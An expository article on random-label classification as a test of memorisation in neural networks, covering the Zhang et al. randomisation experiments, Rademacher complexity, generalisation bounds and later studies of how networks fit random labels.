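# Random-label classification as a test of memorisation, and the Gaussian theory of its error curves

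## What a random-label task is

A random-label task is a classification problem in which each input's label is drawn at random, without regard to the input's content, and then stays fixed while a model trains. The inputs can be photographs, rows of measurements or anything else. No pattern links inputs to labels, so a model can get the training examples right only by memorising them. Statistical physicists have studied for more than four decades how many such labels a simple model can store. The task became well known in machine learning through *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016), in which ordinary image-recognition networks reached zero training error on random labels.

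A classifier is a function h that takes an input x and returns a label. A learning algorithm takes a training set of n labelled examples, (x₁, y₁) up to (xₙ, yₙ), and returns a classifier. The training error is the share of those n examples that the classifier gets wrong. The test error is its probability of getting a new example wrong, which experimenters estimate on examples they held back from training. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, call these the empirical error and the true risk, and call the difference between them the generalisation gap. A classifier with zero training error interpolates its training set. It may or may not generalise, which means predicting the labels of new examples correctly.

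In a small example, the inputs are the points A = (2, 1), B = (1, 2), C = (−1, 2) and D = (−2, 1). The classifier is a perceptron, which multiplies the two coordinates by two weights, adds the results and outputs the sign of the sum. Its decision boundary is a line through the origin, with +1 on one side and −1 on the other. A coin toss sets each point's label, so there are sixteen equally likely labelings. If A and B get +1 and C and D get −1, the vertical axis separates the two groups. If the labels alternate (+1, −1, +1, −1), no line through the origin separates them, because B = 0.8A + 0.6C, so any weights that give A and C positive sums also give B a positive sum. A line through the origin can produce eight of the sixteen labelings, and for each of the other eight the best line gets one point wrong.

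In the binary form of the task, each label is +1 or −1, chosen by a fair coin flip independently of the inputs and the other labels. The usual ten-class form starts from CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 small colour images in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. For example, Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, keep the natural images but replace each training label, once, with one drawn uniformly from the ten classes. If the labels changed on every pass through the data, there would be nothing to memorise. Zhang and colleagues attribute the eventual success of their networks to the labels staying the same from pass to pass.

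### Why test error stays at chance

Suppose the coins gave +, +, −, − and the perceptron settled on the vertical axis. A fifth point turns up at (3, 1), right beside A. The perceptron answers +1. But the label of the new point is a fresh coin toss, so the answer is wrong with probability 1/2, and −1 would have been wrong with probability 1/2 too. The position of the line doesn't enter into it, and neither does the number of training points. Swap the line for a neural network with a billion adjustable weights and the sum is the same:

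P[h(x) ≠ y] = 1/2 for every classifier h and every new input x.

If labels are drawn at random from ten equally likely classes, any classifier has a test error of 90%. With two labels, +1 and −1, every classifier has a test error of 50% only if the labels are equally likely. If 60% of the labels were +1, a classifier that always answered +1 would have a test error of 40%.

Experimenters often leave the true labels on the test images. Even then, with k classes, one should expect a test accuracy of no more than 1/k, mainly because the random training labels have no statistical relationship to the test labels (Hardt and Recht, *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, 2021). This also requires that the algorithm have no built-in information about which class name goes with which picture. A program with a finished cat detector built in would do well on true test labels however badly it was trained.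 A network that starts from random weights has no such information, and since the random draw treats the class names alike, each name is equally likely to be its answer on a new image. The five networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images, which have ten classes, had test accuracies between 9.78% and 10.61%, close to the expected 10%.

Keeping the true test labels has a small drawback. *Bounding generalization error with input compression* (2022) points out that the training and test sets then no longer come from the same distribution, so theorems that assume a common distribution need not hold exactly.

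The test error on random labels is known in advance, so only the training results are informative: whether the model fits every label, at how many examples it starts to fail, and how long the fitting takes. In the binary task, the generalisation gap is 1/2 minus the training error.

### Tasks that resemble it

Label noise ordinarily means that some labels are wrong and the rest still carry a signal. Zhang and colleagues also tested this case, replacing each CIFAR-10 label with a random class with a set probability. The test error rose steadily towards 90% as that probability approached one. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) write ε for the fraction of random labels in a binary problem where a rule supplies the others. A random label agrees with the rule half the time by chance, so only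 a fraction ε/2 of the labels contradict it. The random-label task is the extreme case ε = 1.

Another way to make the labels independent of the inputs is to keep the labels and replace every image with Gaussian noise. The test error is again at chance. Noise images are more widely separated than photographs of, say, cats, which resemble one another, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may be why their networks began to fit noise sooner than they began to fit randomly labelled photographs. Scrambling the pixels removes less information. Applying the same permutation to all images loses none, and even a separate permutation for each image preserves its mix of colours, which might still let a classifier do slightly better than chance.

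Shuffling the test labels differs from a random-label task and doesn't measure memorisation, because a classifier trained on true labels will score at chance against shuffled ones even if it has learned the real pattern perfectly. Statisticians who shuffle labels usually want a permutation test, which Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, describe as a way to assess whether a classifier has found real class structure. *Feature-Based Time-Series Analysis in R using the theft Package* (2022) offers two versions: a quick one that compares shuffled labels with the originals and fits no model, and a slower one that retrains the classifier on shuffled labels. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) recommends rerunning the whole procedure, including training, after shuffling the labels. The training step is then the same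 as in a random-label task, but the statistician uses the held-out accuracy to learn how high it can get by luck, and is not particularly interested in how well the model fitted the shuffled labels.

Random labels can also repeat, and this case causes the most trouble because the test error does not stay at chance. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property such as part of speech from a language model's internal representations. As a control, they drew a random label for each word in the vocabulary and gave it to every occurrence of that word. A probe that has memorised the label of "dog" in training will therefore get "dog" right in a sentence it has never seen. On held-out text, a linear probe scored 71.2% on these random labels and a small neural network scored 92.8%. *Information-Theoretic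 Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) observes that a look-up table would be enough for this task.

The same thing happens in medical data when one patient contributes several records. *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* describes a test that shuffles diagnoses between patients, giving all of a patient's records the same label, and then splits each patient's records between the training and test sets. A classifier can still predict the test labels by recognising individual patients. The proof that test error stays at chance does not apply here because it assumed that each new example's label was drawn independently, whereas these test records share their labels with training records from the same patient.

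### Losses, dimensions and Gaussian clouds

A perceptron computes a score z = θ·x, the weighted sum of the coordinates of x with weights θ, and answers with its sign. A loss function puts a number on how bad that score is when the label is y:

- 0/1 loss: 1 if the sign of z differs from y, otherwise 0
- square loss: ½(y − z)²
- hinge loss: max(0, 1 − yz)

The average 0/1 loss over the training set is the training error. It is awkward to minimise because it jumps, whereas the square and hinge losses are convex (bowl-shaped), so a computer can reliably find their minimum. These losses measure something different from the training error. In the toy case with labels +, +, −, −, the weights that minimise the square loss are (0.6, 0), and the four scores are 1.2, 0.6, −0.6 and −1.2. Every sign is right, so the training error is zero, but the average square loss is 0.05 because the scores overshoot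 or undershoot their targets of +1 and −1. The hinge loss is zero when every score is at least 1 on the correct side, which the weights (1, 0) achieve.

Ridge regularisation adds a penalty on large weights. In the form that Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels*, use, training means choosing θ to minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ·xᵢ, yᵢ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

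where ℓ is the loss, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.5 and the square loss, the toy weights shrink from (0.6, 0) to (0.5, 0), and the average loss rises from 0.05 to 0.0625. A penalty of this kind makes the fit to the training labels worse on purpose. Theorists often study the limit in which λ shrinks to zero. If the square-loss problem then has many exact solutions, the limit selects the one with the smallest weights.

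How hard the labels are to fit depends on the number of examples, n, relative to the number of coordinates the classifier sees, p. The value of p can differ from the raw dimension d of the data, since practitioners often transform an image before giving it to a linear classifier. The ratio α = n/p is the number of examples per coordinate, and in the toy case it is 4/2 = 2. The theory works in the proportional limit, where n and p both grow without bound while α stays fixed. In that limit, random fluctuations between training sets average out, and the training error and training loss become deterministic functions of α.

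Calculating those functions requires an assumption about the inputs, traditionally that they form a Gaussian cloud, a set of points drawn from a single multivariate normal distribution. The mean μ and covariance Σ fully determine this distribution. The mean is the cloud's centre. The covariance is a p × p table whose diagonal entries give the spread of each coordinate and whose other entries give how much each pair of coordinates varies together. When Σ is the identity matrix, the cloud is equally wide in every direction, and other choices can stretch and tilt it. A Gaussian mixture has several clouds, each with its own mean, covariance and share of the points, so it can imitate data that come in clumps. In a random-label task, the coin flip that sets a point's label doesn't depend on which clump the point came from.

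### Rademacher complexity

Learning theorists had a use for random labels well before anyone tried them on deep networks. The Rademacher complexity of a class of classifiers H measures how well the best member of the class can match random ±1 labels on given inputs:

R(H) = E_σ [ max over h in H of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

Here σ₁, …, σₙ are fair coin tosses worth +1 or −1, and E_σ is the average over all the ways they can fall. (Some definitions average over the inputs as well.) If h also answers with ±1, each product σᵢh(xᵢ) is +1 for a hit and −1 for a miss, so the average product equals 1 minus twice the share of misses. The classifier with the largest average product is therefore the one with the lowest training error, and

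R(H) = 1 − 2 × (lowest training error on random labels, averaged over labelings).

For the four points, half the labelings allow a perfect fit, and for the other half the best classifier gets one point wrong. The average lowest error is therefore 1/8, and the complexity is 3/4. The complexity would be 0 for a class with only one classifier and 1 for a class that could realise all sixteen labelings.

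In *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses* (2019), Abbara, Aubin and colleagues connect this identity to the smallest achievable number of errors divided by the dimension, which physicists had been computing for decades. This minimum equals (α/2)(1 − R), with a factor α because there are α examples per dimension. Gerace and colleagues give the same expression for the error per example, which should not include the factor α. For large α, their formula would give an error rate above 100%.

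Nobody can search every setting of a large neural network's weights to find the maximum in the definition. Instead, one can train the network on random labels and measure how well it fits them. This can only underestimate the complexity, since training may miss the best fit. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, use a less direct measure. They attach an extra output layer to a network that is learning its normal task, have that layer predict random labels fixed at the start of training, and use its accuracy as a proxy for the complexity.

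## The randomisation test of 2017 and what follows from it

Zhang and colleagues released their paper in 2016 and presented it at a conference in 2017. They trained standard image classifiers on true labels and again on random labels, keeping everything else the same. Training on random labels went almost as well as training on true ones. If such networks could only pick up real patterns, it should have stalled or slowed greatly.

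### The experiments

The test used six versions of the data. Three kept the images intact and had true, partly corrupted or random labels. Of the other three, one shuffled the pixels of every image with the same permutation, one used a new permutation for each image, and one replaced the images with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance.

Five networks trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Two were small versions of Inception, a convolutional network (one that slides small filters across the image), with and without batch normalisation, a step that rescales each layer's outputs. The third was a small AlexNet, an older convolutional design. The last two were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain stacks of fully connected layers. Each network had between 24 and 35 weights per training image. The training method was stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the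 weights to lower the loss on a small batch of examples. These are the results with all explicit regularisation off:

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 82.00% | 100% | 10.12% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
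| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

All five networks reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. Only three fitted every random label, and the smallest network got about 330 of the 50,000 wrong, but these errors hardly matter for the argument. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, draw the lesson that we could learn "nothing at all" about test performance from training performance.

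The second dataset was ImageNet, with 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes. A larger network, Inception V3, fitted 95.20% of the random labels and scored 0.11% on the test set, where chance is 0.1%. On the true labels, also without regularisers, it reached 99.53% training accuracy and 59.80% test accuracy. Zhang and colleagues did not adjust the learning rate or any other hyperparameter (a setting chosen before training) when they switched to random labels, and they thought some tuning would probably have let the network fit the remaining 5% or so.

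Training took longer on random labels than on true ones, but only by a small constant factor. Training on partly corrupted labels took an intermediate time, and on CIFAR-10 the networks fitted these labels perfectly at every level of corruption. Test accuracy declined only gradually as corruption increased, so the networks must have been using whatever signal was left while also fitting the wrong labels.

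Regularisation had less effect than textbooks suggest. Inception V3 still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels when trained with weight decay (the ridge penalty of the previous section) and dropout (which switches off random units during training). With true labels on CIFAR-10, removing both weight decay and random cropping lowered the small Inception's test accuracy from 89.05% to 85.75%. With true labels on ImageNet, removing all regularisers lowered test accuracy more, from 77.84% to 59.80%, but augmenting the training images alone brought it back up to 72.95%.

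The one exception was AlexNet with weight decay, which failed to converge on random CIFAR-10 labels, while the small Inception and the MLPs still fitted them perfectly with weight decay. With the same penalty and true labels, AlexNet reached 100% training accuracy and 77.36% test accuracy. The experiment does not establish whether AlexNet trained with weight decay can memorise random labels, because nobody tuned the settings for them.

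### The argument

The case against the older explanations of generalisation can be set out in four steps:

1. On true labels the small Inception has a generalisation gap of about 14 percentage points. On random labels the gap is about 90.
2. The two runs share the architecture, the images, the number of examples and the training procedure. Only the labels differ.
3. Any quantity that depends only on what the runs share has the same value in both.
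4. If such a quantity gives a valid upper limit on the gap, the limit must be at least 90 points for random labels. It is therefore at least 90 points for true labels too, where the real gap is 14.

So no quantity of this kind can explain why the network generalises on the true labels. In *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, an updated republication of the paper, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021) turn this into a test for any proposed measure of generalisation. A measure fails if it takes the same value on the natural data and the randomised data.

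The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way, so it does not depend on the training labels. Bounds based on it are uninformative here because they need many more examples than that dimension, and there are not that many. Fitting one random labelling does not prove that a network could fit all of them, but a random labelling is very unlikely to be one of a few easy cases. Zhang and colleagues also construct a two-layer network that can fit any labels.

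Rademacher complexity fails for a similar reason, since a class of functions that fits random labels perfectly has the maximum complexity of 1. For classifiers that answer ±1, the standard upper bound on test error is the training error plus the complexity and a small term. With a complexity of 1, the bound is at least 1, so it doesn't rule out any test error. Zhang and colleagues worked with ten classes, so they inferred this result for related two-class problems rather than measuring it.

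A training algorithm is uniformly stable if replacing any one example in any training set barely changes the resulting classifier's loss at any point. An algorithm that fits whatever labels it receives is not uniformly stable. If we change the label of one photograph from "dog" to "airplane" and retrain, the network will classify that photograph as "airplane", so its 0/1 loss there against the label "dog" rises from 0 to 1. This happens even if all the other labels are true. Weaker notions of stability take the data into account, so this argument does not apply to them, but the weakest is equivalent to bounding the generalisation gap itself, and theorists have found it difficult to use.

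### Whether both runs reach the same models

Gradient descent may reach only a few of the enormous number of functions that a network's architecture can express. Zhang and colleagues call the size of this reachable set the effective capacity. Their experiment bears on it because gradient descent did find networks that fitted the random labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues infer that the reachable set is not simple enough for the classical bounds. If it were, training error on random labels would have been close to the test error of about 90%, but it was near zero.

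The weak point is the word "reachable". Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, give it a formal definition:

EC(A) = {h : h is in A(D) for some dataset D}

Here A is the whole learning algorithm, including the architecture and the training procedure, and A(D) is the set of classifiers it can return on the dataset D. D may be any dataset, including one with random labels, so the classifiers found on randomly labelled data count towards the effective capacity even if training on correctly labelled photographs would never produce them. The set of classifiers that training reaches on natural data could be much smaller. The 2017 experiments did not measure that set, and Arpit and colleagues conclude that a useful notion of capacity has to depend on the data. Attri and Guth found that two networks that have memorised the same random labels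 from different starting weights make different predictions on new images, unlike networks that generalise.

The randomisation test shows that networks could memorise real data, but not that they do. Zhang and colleagues wrote only that the models are "in principle rich enough to memorize the training data". A network with 100% training accuracy on true labels may have learned what cats and trucks look like, or it may have learned most of the pattern and stored the odd cases separately. The small Inception can't have relied on storage alone, because it got 85.75% of new photographs right, and a look-up table would do no better than chance on them. The test doesn't measure how much storage accompanies the learning, but Arpit and colleagues concluded from their experiments that networks do not fit real data by brute force.

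Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, proved that the classical approach can fail even when it counts only the classifiers that training reaches on natural data. Most classical bounds rely on uniform convergence, which requires the training error to be close to the test error for every classifier in the class at once. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed three cases, one of them just a linear classifier, in which gradient descent reaches only classifiers with a test error below some small ε. Even when the class contains only these classifiers, the best two-sided uniform convergence bound on the gap between training and test error is at least about 1 − ε, so it is nearly useless.

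The classifiers in these examples do well on new data because their decision boundaries are mostly simple, but the boundaries also have tiny irregularities that come from the particular training set. A bound that must hold for every classifier on the same sample has to allow for samples that hit one classifier's irregularities, which is why it is so loose. Nagarajan and Kolter add that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation. In one such case without a useful direct bound, Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, bounded the error of the interpolating classifier through a surrogate, a related classifier from a class where uniform convergence does give a tight bound. Nagarajan and Kolter's result therefore rules out applying uniform convergence directly to the learned classifier in these cases, but not using it as one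 step in a longer proof.

### Whether norms and margins escape

The argument does not rule out quantities that depend on the trained weights, since training on different labels produces different weights. A natural candidate combines the size of the weights with the margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The margin alone is unsuitable because scaling up the weights can enlarge it without changing any of the network's answers.

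Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels. The raw margins looked similar. They then divided the margins by the network's spectral complexity, which is roughly the most that its layers together can stretch the difference between two inputs, times a correction factor. The divided margins were clearly smaller for random labels, so the bound on the error is larger, as it should be.

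The same measure worked less well on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. The normalised margins on CIFAR-100 with *true* labels were about as poor as those on CIFAR-10 with random labels. Bartlett and colleagues regard this as consistent with the network's large test error on CIFAR-100. But even a bad CIFAR-100 classifier normally beats the 1% accuracy expected by chance, so the measure does not cleanly distinguish a network that has learned a little from one that has learned nothing.

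*Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) compared four measures of weight size, each adjusted for the margin, in a convolutional network trained to zero error on subsets of CIFAR-10. All four were higher for random labels than for true ones, and the difference grew with the number of training examples. This makes sense because the network has to memorise each new random label, whereas it can mostly predict a new correct label from what it has already learned.

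Random labels have since become a routine check on new generalisation bounds. *Generalization bounds via distillation* (2021) calls them a "standard sanity check". It reports that after distillation, in which a simpler network learns to imitate the original, randomising only 25% of the labels noticeably shrinks the margins. *Bounding generalization error with input compression* found its bound considerably higher for random labels than for natural ones on three image datasets.

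A measure that passes the check may still favour the worse of two classifiers. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a kernel method, which is a linear classifier on a very large number of derived coordinates. Of all the exact fits, they took the one whose weights had the smallest norm. That norm was about 220, and the test error was 1.2%. When they first passed the images through a wavelet transform, the norm rose to 390 but the test error fell to 0.6%, so choosing the classifier with the smaller norm would have meant choosing the less accurate one.

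Nagarajan and Kolter found a similar problem with the neural-network bounds, including the one from Bartlett and colleagues. They trained a five-layer network on MNIST, one example at a time, with training sets of different sizes m. The test error fell as m^(−0.43), but the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. At those rates, doubling the training set cuts the error by about a quarter and raises the bound by about 60%. The problem was less severe with larger batches. A measure can therefore distinguish random labels from true ones and still grow with more data while the test error falls.

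### What a worst-case bound promises

An experiment can't refute statistical learning theory, which consists of theorems, although some readers took the 2017 result as a refutation. If the class of models is simple, a classical bound guarantees that the gap between training and test error is small, with high probability and for every distribution of the data. The experiment shows that large networks don't meet this condition, so the theorem makes no prediction about them. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a simple class is necessary for a guarantee that covers every distribution. A complex class may still do well on the distributions that people care about.

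*Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) gives a rough argument for why the Rademacher bound is so loose. It treats random labels, which have no rule to learn, as the worst case, and assumes that the generalisation gap on real data is never larger than the gap on random labels. This gives a bound of half the Rademacher complexity, which differs from the exact theorem but has the same form. Because the bound must also hold for random labels, it is far too loose for data with a rule to learn, such as labelled photographs.

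Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017), in *Generalization in Deep Learning*, also trace the "apparent paradox" to a difference in assumptions, and they offer bounds based on a held-out validation set, which can be numerically tight. These bounds pass the randomisation test easily, because the error on held-out images is about 90% when the labels are random, but they do not explain why a network generalises. The 2017 experiment weakened the explanation that large networks generalise because they belong to a simple class or because regularisation makes them simple, and a good numerical bound does not automatically replace that explanation.

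### The 2021 retrospective and the main dissent

The 2021 republication kept the experiments and added a short survey of later work. It covers tighter bounds, the kinds of solution that gradient descent tends to find without any explicit penalty, and double descent, where test error falls again as models grow past the size needed to interpolate. Zhang and colleagues still considered a full mathematical account of deep learning a challenge. The 2021 conclusion omits the original's statement that nobody had yet found a precise measure under which these enormous models count as simple.

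Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the sentence was wrong in the first place and that generalisation never needed rethinking. He points to bounds that give each classifier h a prior probability P(h), fixed before anyone sees the training labels. With the 0/1 loss, the simplest such bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

test error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

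The size of the class doesn't appear in the penalty. A classifier with a short description can have a high prior probability, and therefore a small penalty, even if it belongs to a class that could fit anything.

The bound is uninformative on random labels, as any valid bound should be. There are 2ⁿ ways to label n inputs with ±1, and each classifier fits exactly one of them. The prior probabilities add up to 1, so the classifiers that fit a given labelling have a total prior probability of 2⁻ⁿ on average. For a typical random labelling, ln(1/P(h)) is therefore about n ln 2 or more, and the penalty is at least about √(ln 2 / 2) ≈ 0.59. The bound on the error is then at least about 59%, when the error is already known to be 50%. The penalty can be much smaller on true labels. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 test error of a network with millions of weights.

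PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea from single classifiers to probability distributions over classifiers. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017) computed them for networks trained on a two-class version of MNIST, with either true or random labels. According to Wilson's summary, the bounds were informative for the true labels and vacuous for the random ones. He fairly complains that the 2021 survey covers this line of work in a single sentence.

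Wilson also argues that this behaviour is not unique to neural networks. A Gaussian process, an older statistical method that puts a prior directly on functions, can fit CIFAR-10 with no training error even when some of the labels have been altered, and its test performance declines steadily as the share of altered labels rises. Even a polynomial of degree 150 can show the same behaviour in a small example if the penalty on its coefficients increases with their order. It describes simple data with its low-order terms but is flexible enough to fit pure noise.

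The randomisation test never ruled out bounds of this kind, because they depend on the classifier that training produces. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a recent text on deep learning theory, similarly argues that bounds based on the architecture alone are usually too weak, and that an informative bound must also use something like margins, compression, priors or the geometry of the data. Wilson seems right on this point, and the title of the 2016 paper claimed more than its experiments could support.

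It is less clear whether the bounds *explain* generalisation. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that a bound with a prior is tight only if the classifiers that fit the data happen to have a high prior probability. For photographs they evidently do, but this leaves open why the true labels of natural images should have short descriptions in terms of a neural network's weights. Wilson answers that networks and real-world data share a bias towards simplicity, and cites supporting experiments. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider this a substantive assumption about the world that the theorem uses but does not prove.

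## How fitting random labels differs from learning real ones

Zhang and colleagues' networks could fit random labels almost as well as true ones, which leaves open whether they learned both in the same way. Arpit and colleagues studied this question in 2017. They treated memorisation as the behaviour of a network trained on noise, then looked for the same behaviour on real data. The noise was either random labels on real images or Gaussian noise in place of the images. Their networks were MLPs with two hidden layers on MNIST digits and a small AlexNet on CIFAR-10.

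### Signs that the two processes differ

If a network stored its examples one by one, no example should be much easier to learn than another. To test this, Arpit and colleagues trained an MLP for one epoch (one pass through the training set) from 100 random starting points, and counted how often it got each of 1,000 examples wrong. On real data, it got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. On noise images, the counts varied only about as much as they would if every example had the same chance of being classified correctly. On real images with random labels, the counts varied less than on real data but more than chance would explain, so even with random labels the network was using something the images had in common.

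They also measured how much each training image influenced later training. If L_t is the loss after t updates, the influence of an image x is the size of the gradient ∂L_t/∂x, averaged over the updates. This is roughly how much the loss would have changed if x had been slightly different. Computing it means differentiating through every step of training, which takes a lot of computation, so they used a network with two layers of 16 units and trained it on only 1,000 shrunken digits. Only some of the images had a large influence when the data was real, but nearly all did when it was noise. Real and random data still gave different results when every example had its own class, so that the network had to tell them all apart.

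A third measure, the critical sample ratio, estimates how crowded the decision boundaries are. A held-out image x is critical if the network gives a different answer for some point that differs from x by at most r in every pixel. The ratio is the share of held-out images that are critical. Arpit and colleagues set r to 0.3 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, a change far too small to see. The ratio rose during training on all kinds of data, and it was higher for both kinds of noise than for real images. A network that has fitted noise therefore divides up the space of images more finely. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that networks trained on random labels were also more sensitive than those trained on true labels to having units switched off or random noise added to the units' activity.

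In the best-known experiment from 2017, Arpit and colleagues put random labels on 20% to 80% of the training set. Accuracy on held-out data peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set. It then fell as the network went on to fit the random labels, and the critical sample ratio rose sharply. They concluded that networks learn simple patterns first and memorise what is left over.

Accuracy does not always fall in this way, though. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) trained networks on data that included randomly labelled images of cats and dogs. At the two larger network sizes, with about 10 or 100 parameters per training example, the deeper networks reached their lowest test error only after they had fitted every random label. These networks may still have learned patterns before noise, but stopping early would have raised their test error. Arpit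 and colleagues had also noticed that extra size can help. On MNIST, they needed a larger network to get the best held-out accuracy with noisy examples than with clean data, and they suggested that a large network can fit the noise without disturbing what it has learned about the rest. They saw no such relationship for random labels on CIFAR-10.

Regularisation also affects the two kinds of fitting differently. Arpit and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with true labels and with random labels, using dropout, weight decay or added noise at many strengths. Dropout was the most effective at limiting training accuracy on random labels without reducing accuracy on real held-out images. It worked especially well with adversarial training, which adds deliberately perturbed images to the training set. Zhang and colleagues had found that networks can often fit random labels despite regularisation.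 The two results are compatible, because a regulariser may greatly slow memorisation without making it impossible.

### Twenty networks, one set of random labels

Attri and Guth compared what memorising networks do with images they have never seen. They trained 20 convolutional networks on each of three versions of CIFAR-10: one with true labels, one with random labels, and one with random pixels in place of the images. Within each version, the networks had the same data and settings and differed only in their starting weights. Each network gives a probability to every class, so one can measure the disagreement on an image with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

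JSD = H(p̄) − (1/20) Σₘ H(pₘ)

Here pₘ is the list of class probabilities from network m, p̄ is the average of the 20 lists, and H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If all 20 networks assign an image probability 1 of being a cat, both terms are zero and so is the divergence. If ten assign probability 1 to "cat" and ten to "dog", each network's entropy is still zero, but the average is split evenly between the two classes, so the divergence is one bit.

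With true labels, the networks agreed closely on both training and test images. With random labels, their predictions diverged during memorisation and then converged almost perfectly on the training images. On the test images, the networks grew more confident and disagreed more. With random pixels, they disagreed about as much as if each network's top class had been chosen independently. With random labels, the disagreement stayed somewhat below that level, which may mean that the networks had a little in common, but Attri and Guth offer the comparison as a description, not a test.

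This rules out one simple account of memorisation, in which every network gives a new image the label of the nearest training image and all networks measure distance in the same way. Such networks would agree on new images, even though their answers would be no better than chance. Each network could still be copying the nearest label under its own measure of distance.

Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, had reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They compared two copies of one network with different starting weights, a larger version of it, and a network with another architecture. They used an image generator to produce pictures that the first copy assigned strongly to one class, and checked how the other three responded. All four responded almost identically after training on true labels, but even the two copies differed after training on random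 ones. They summed this up as "One way to Learn and N ways to Memorize". When they randomised only some of the labels, the networks grew less alike as the share of random labels rose, with no sharp switch from learning to memorising.

The weights also differ. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the inner layers of a network trained on true labels have low rank, meaning that they act mainly along a few directions, while training on random labels gives a much higher rank. Neighbouring layers also come to share their main directions during training, but this match lasts only with true labels and later disappears with random ones. That would fit the idea that networks look for shared patterns before they start to memorise, although nobody has shown that the match between layers is a sign of finding a pattern.

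### Training time and the size of the training set

Each extra random label is one more thing to store, so a larger training set should need more epochs. Arpit and colleagues found this when they replaced varying shares of the MNIST images with Gaussian noise and counted the epochs an MLP with 4,096 units per layer took to reach 100% training accuracy. The count rose with the number of examples, and much more for noise than for real digits.

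Attri and Guth found the opposite. They trained networks of eight widths on five subsets of CIFAR-10, from 3,125 to 50,000 examples, in the same three versions as before. They trained each combination once under a fixed policy, with a batch size of 108 and a learning rate (the size of each step) of 0.01, and once under a scaled policy, which increased both in proportion to the size of the training set. Each of the 240 runs had a limit of 100 epochs.

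Larger training sets required wider networks, and the smallest width that could fit the data followed a roughly straight line against training-set size on logarithmic axes. Under the fixed policy, the slope was between 0.2 and 0.4 for true labels, about 0.4 for random labels, and between 0.5 and 0.7 for random pixels. A slope of 0.4 means that doubling the number of examples requires a network about 32% wider. The number of weights grows roughly as the square of the width, so a slope of 0.5 would mean a constant number of weights per example. As the training set grows, the number of weights needed per example falls slightly for random labels and stays about constant or rises for random pixels. Under the scaled policy the slopes were 0.3–0.6, 0.35–0.48 and 0.54–0.93, in the same order. Training was limited to 100 epochs, so a network of a given width might be able to fit more examples if trained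 for longer.

The surprise was in the training times. For networks four times the base width, the number of epochs needed to reach 95% training accuracy on n examples closely followed

t₉₅(n) = a + b/n

Under the fixed policy, a was about 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels, while b was between 72,000 and 78,000 in all three cases. With b = 75,000, fitting random labels takes about 59 epochs for 3,125 examples but only 36 for 50,000. A network therefore has to see each random label fewer times when there are more of them, which we would expect only for true labels.

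Attri and Guth infer that arbitrary examples are not memorised independently and that adding unrelated ones can speed up memorisation of the rest. The formula is also consistent with a simpler explanation. One epoch takes *n*/108 updates, so the total number of updates is (*an* + *b*)/108. This is a fixed *b*/108 updates, or about 700, plus *a* passes through the data. A small training set has few updates per epoch, so it needs many epochs to get through the first 700. If so, the network needs some initial training, for which almost any data will do, and memorising one example need not make others easier to memorise. The total number of updates still grows with the training set, from about 1,700 for 3,125 random labels to about 16,800 for 50,000.

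The scaled policy partly tests this. It keeps the number of updates per epoch at about 29, so a fixed requirement of 700 updates would take 24 epochs at every training-set size, and larger sets should lose their advantage. They kept it for random labels, but the scaled policy also takes larger steps on larger sets. The requirement may therefore depend on the number of steps multiplied by their size, in which case both policies would give a term of the form b/n. For random pixels, the advantage did disappear at the larger sizes, and the three largest runs never reached complete memorisation within the limit.

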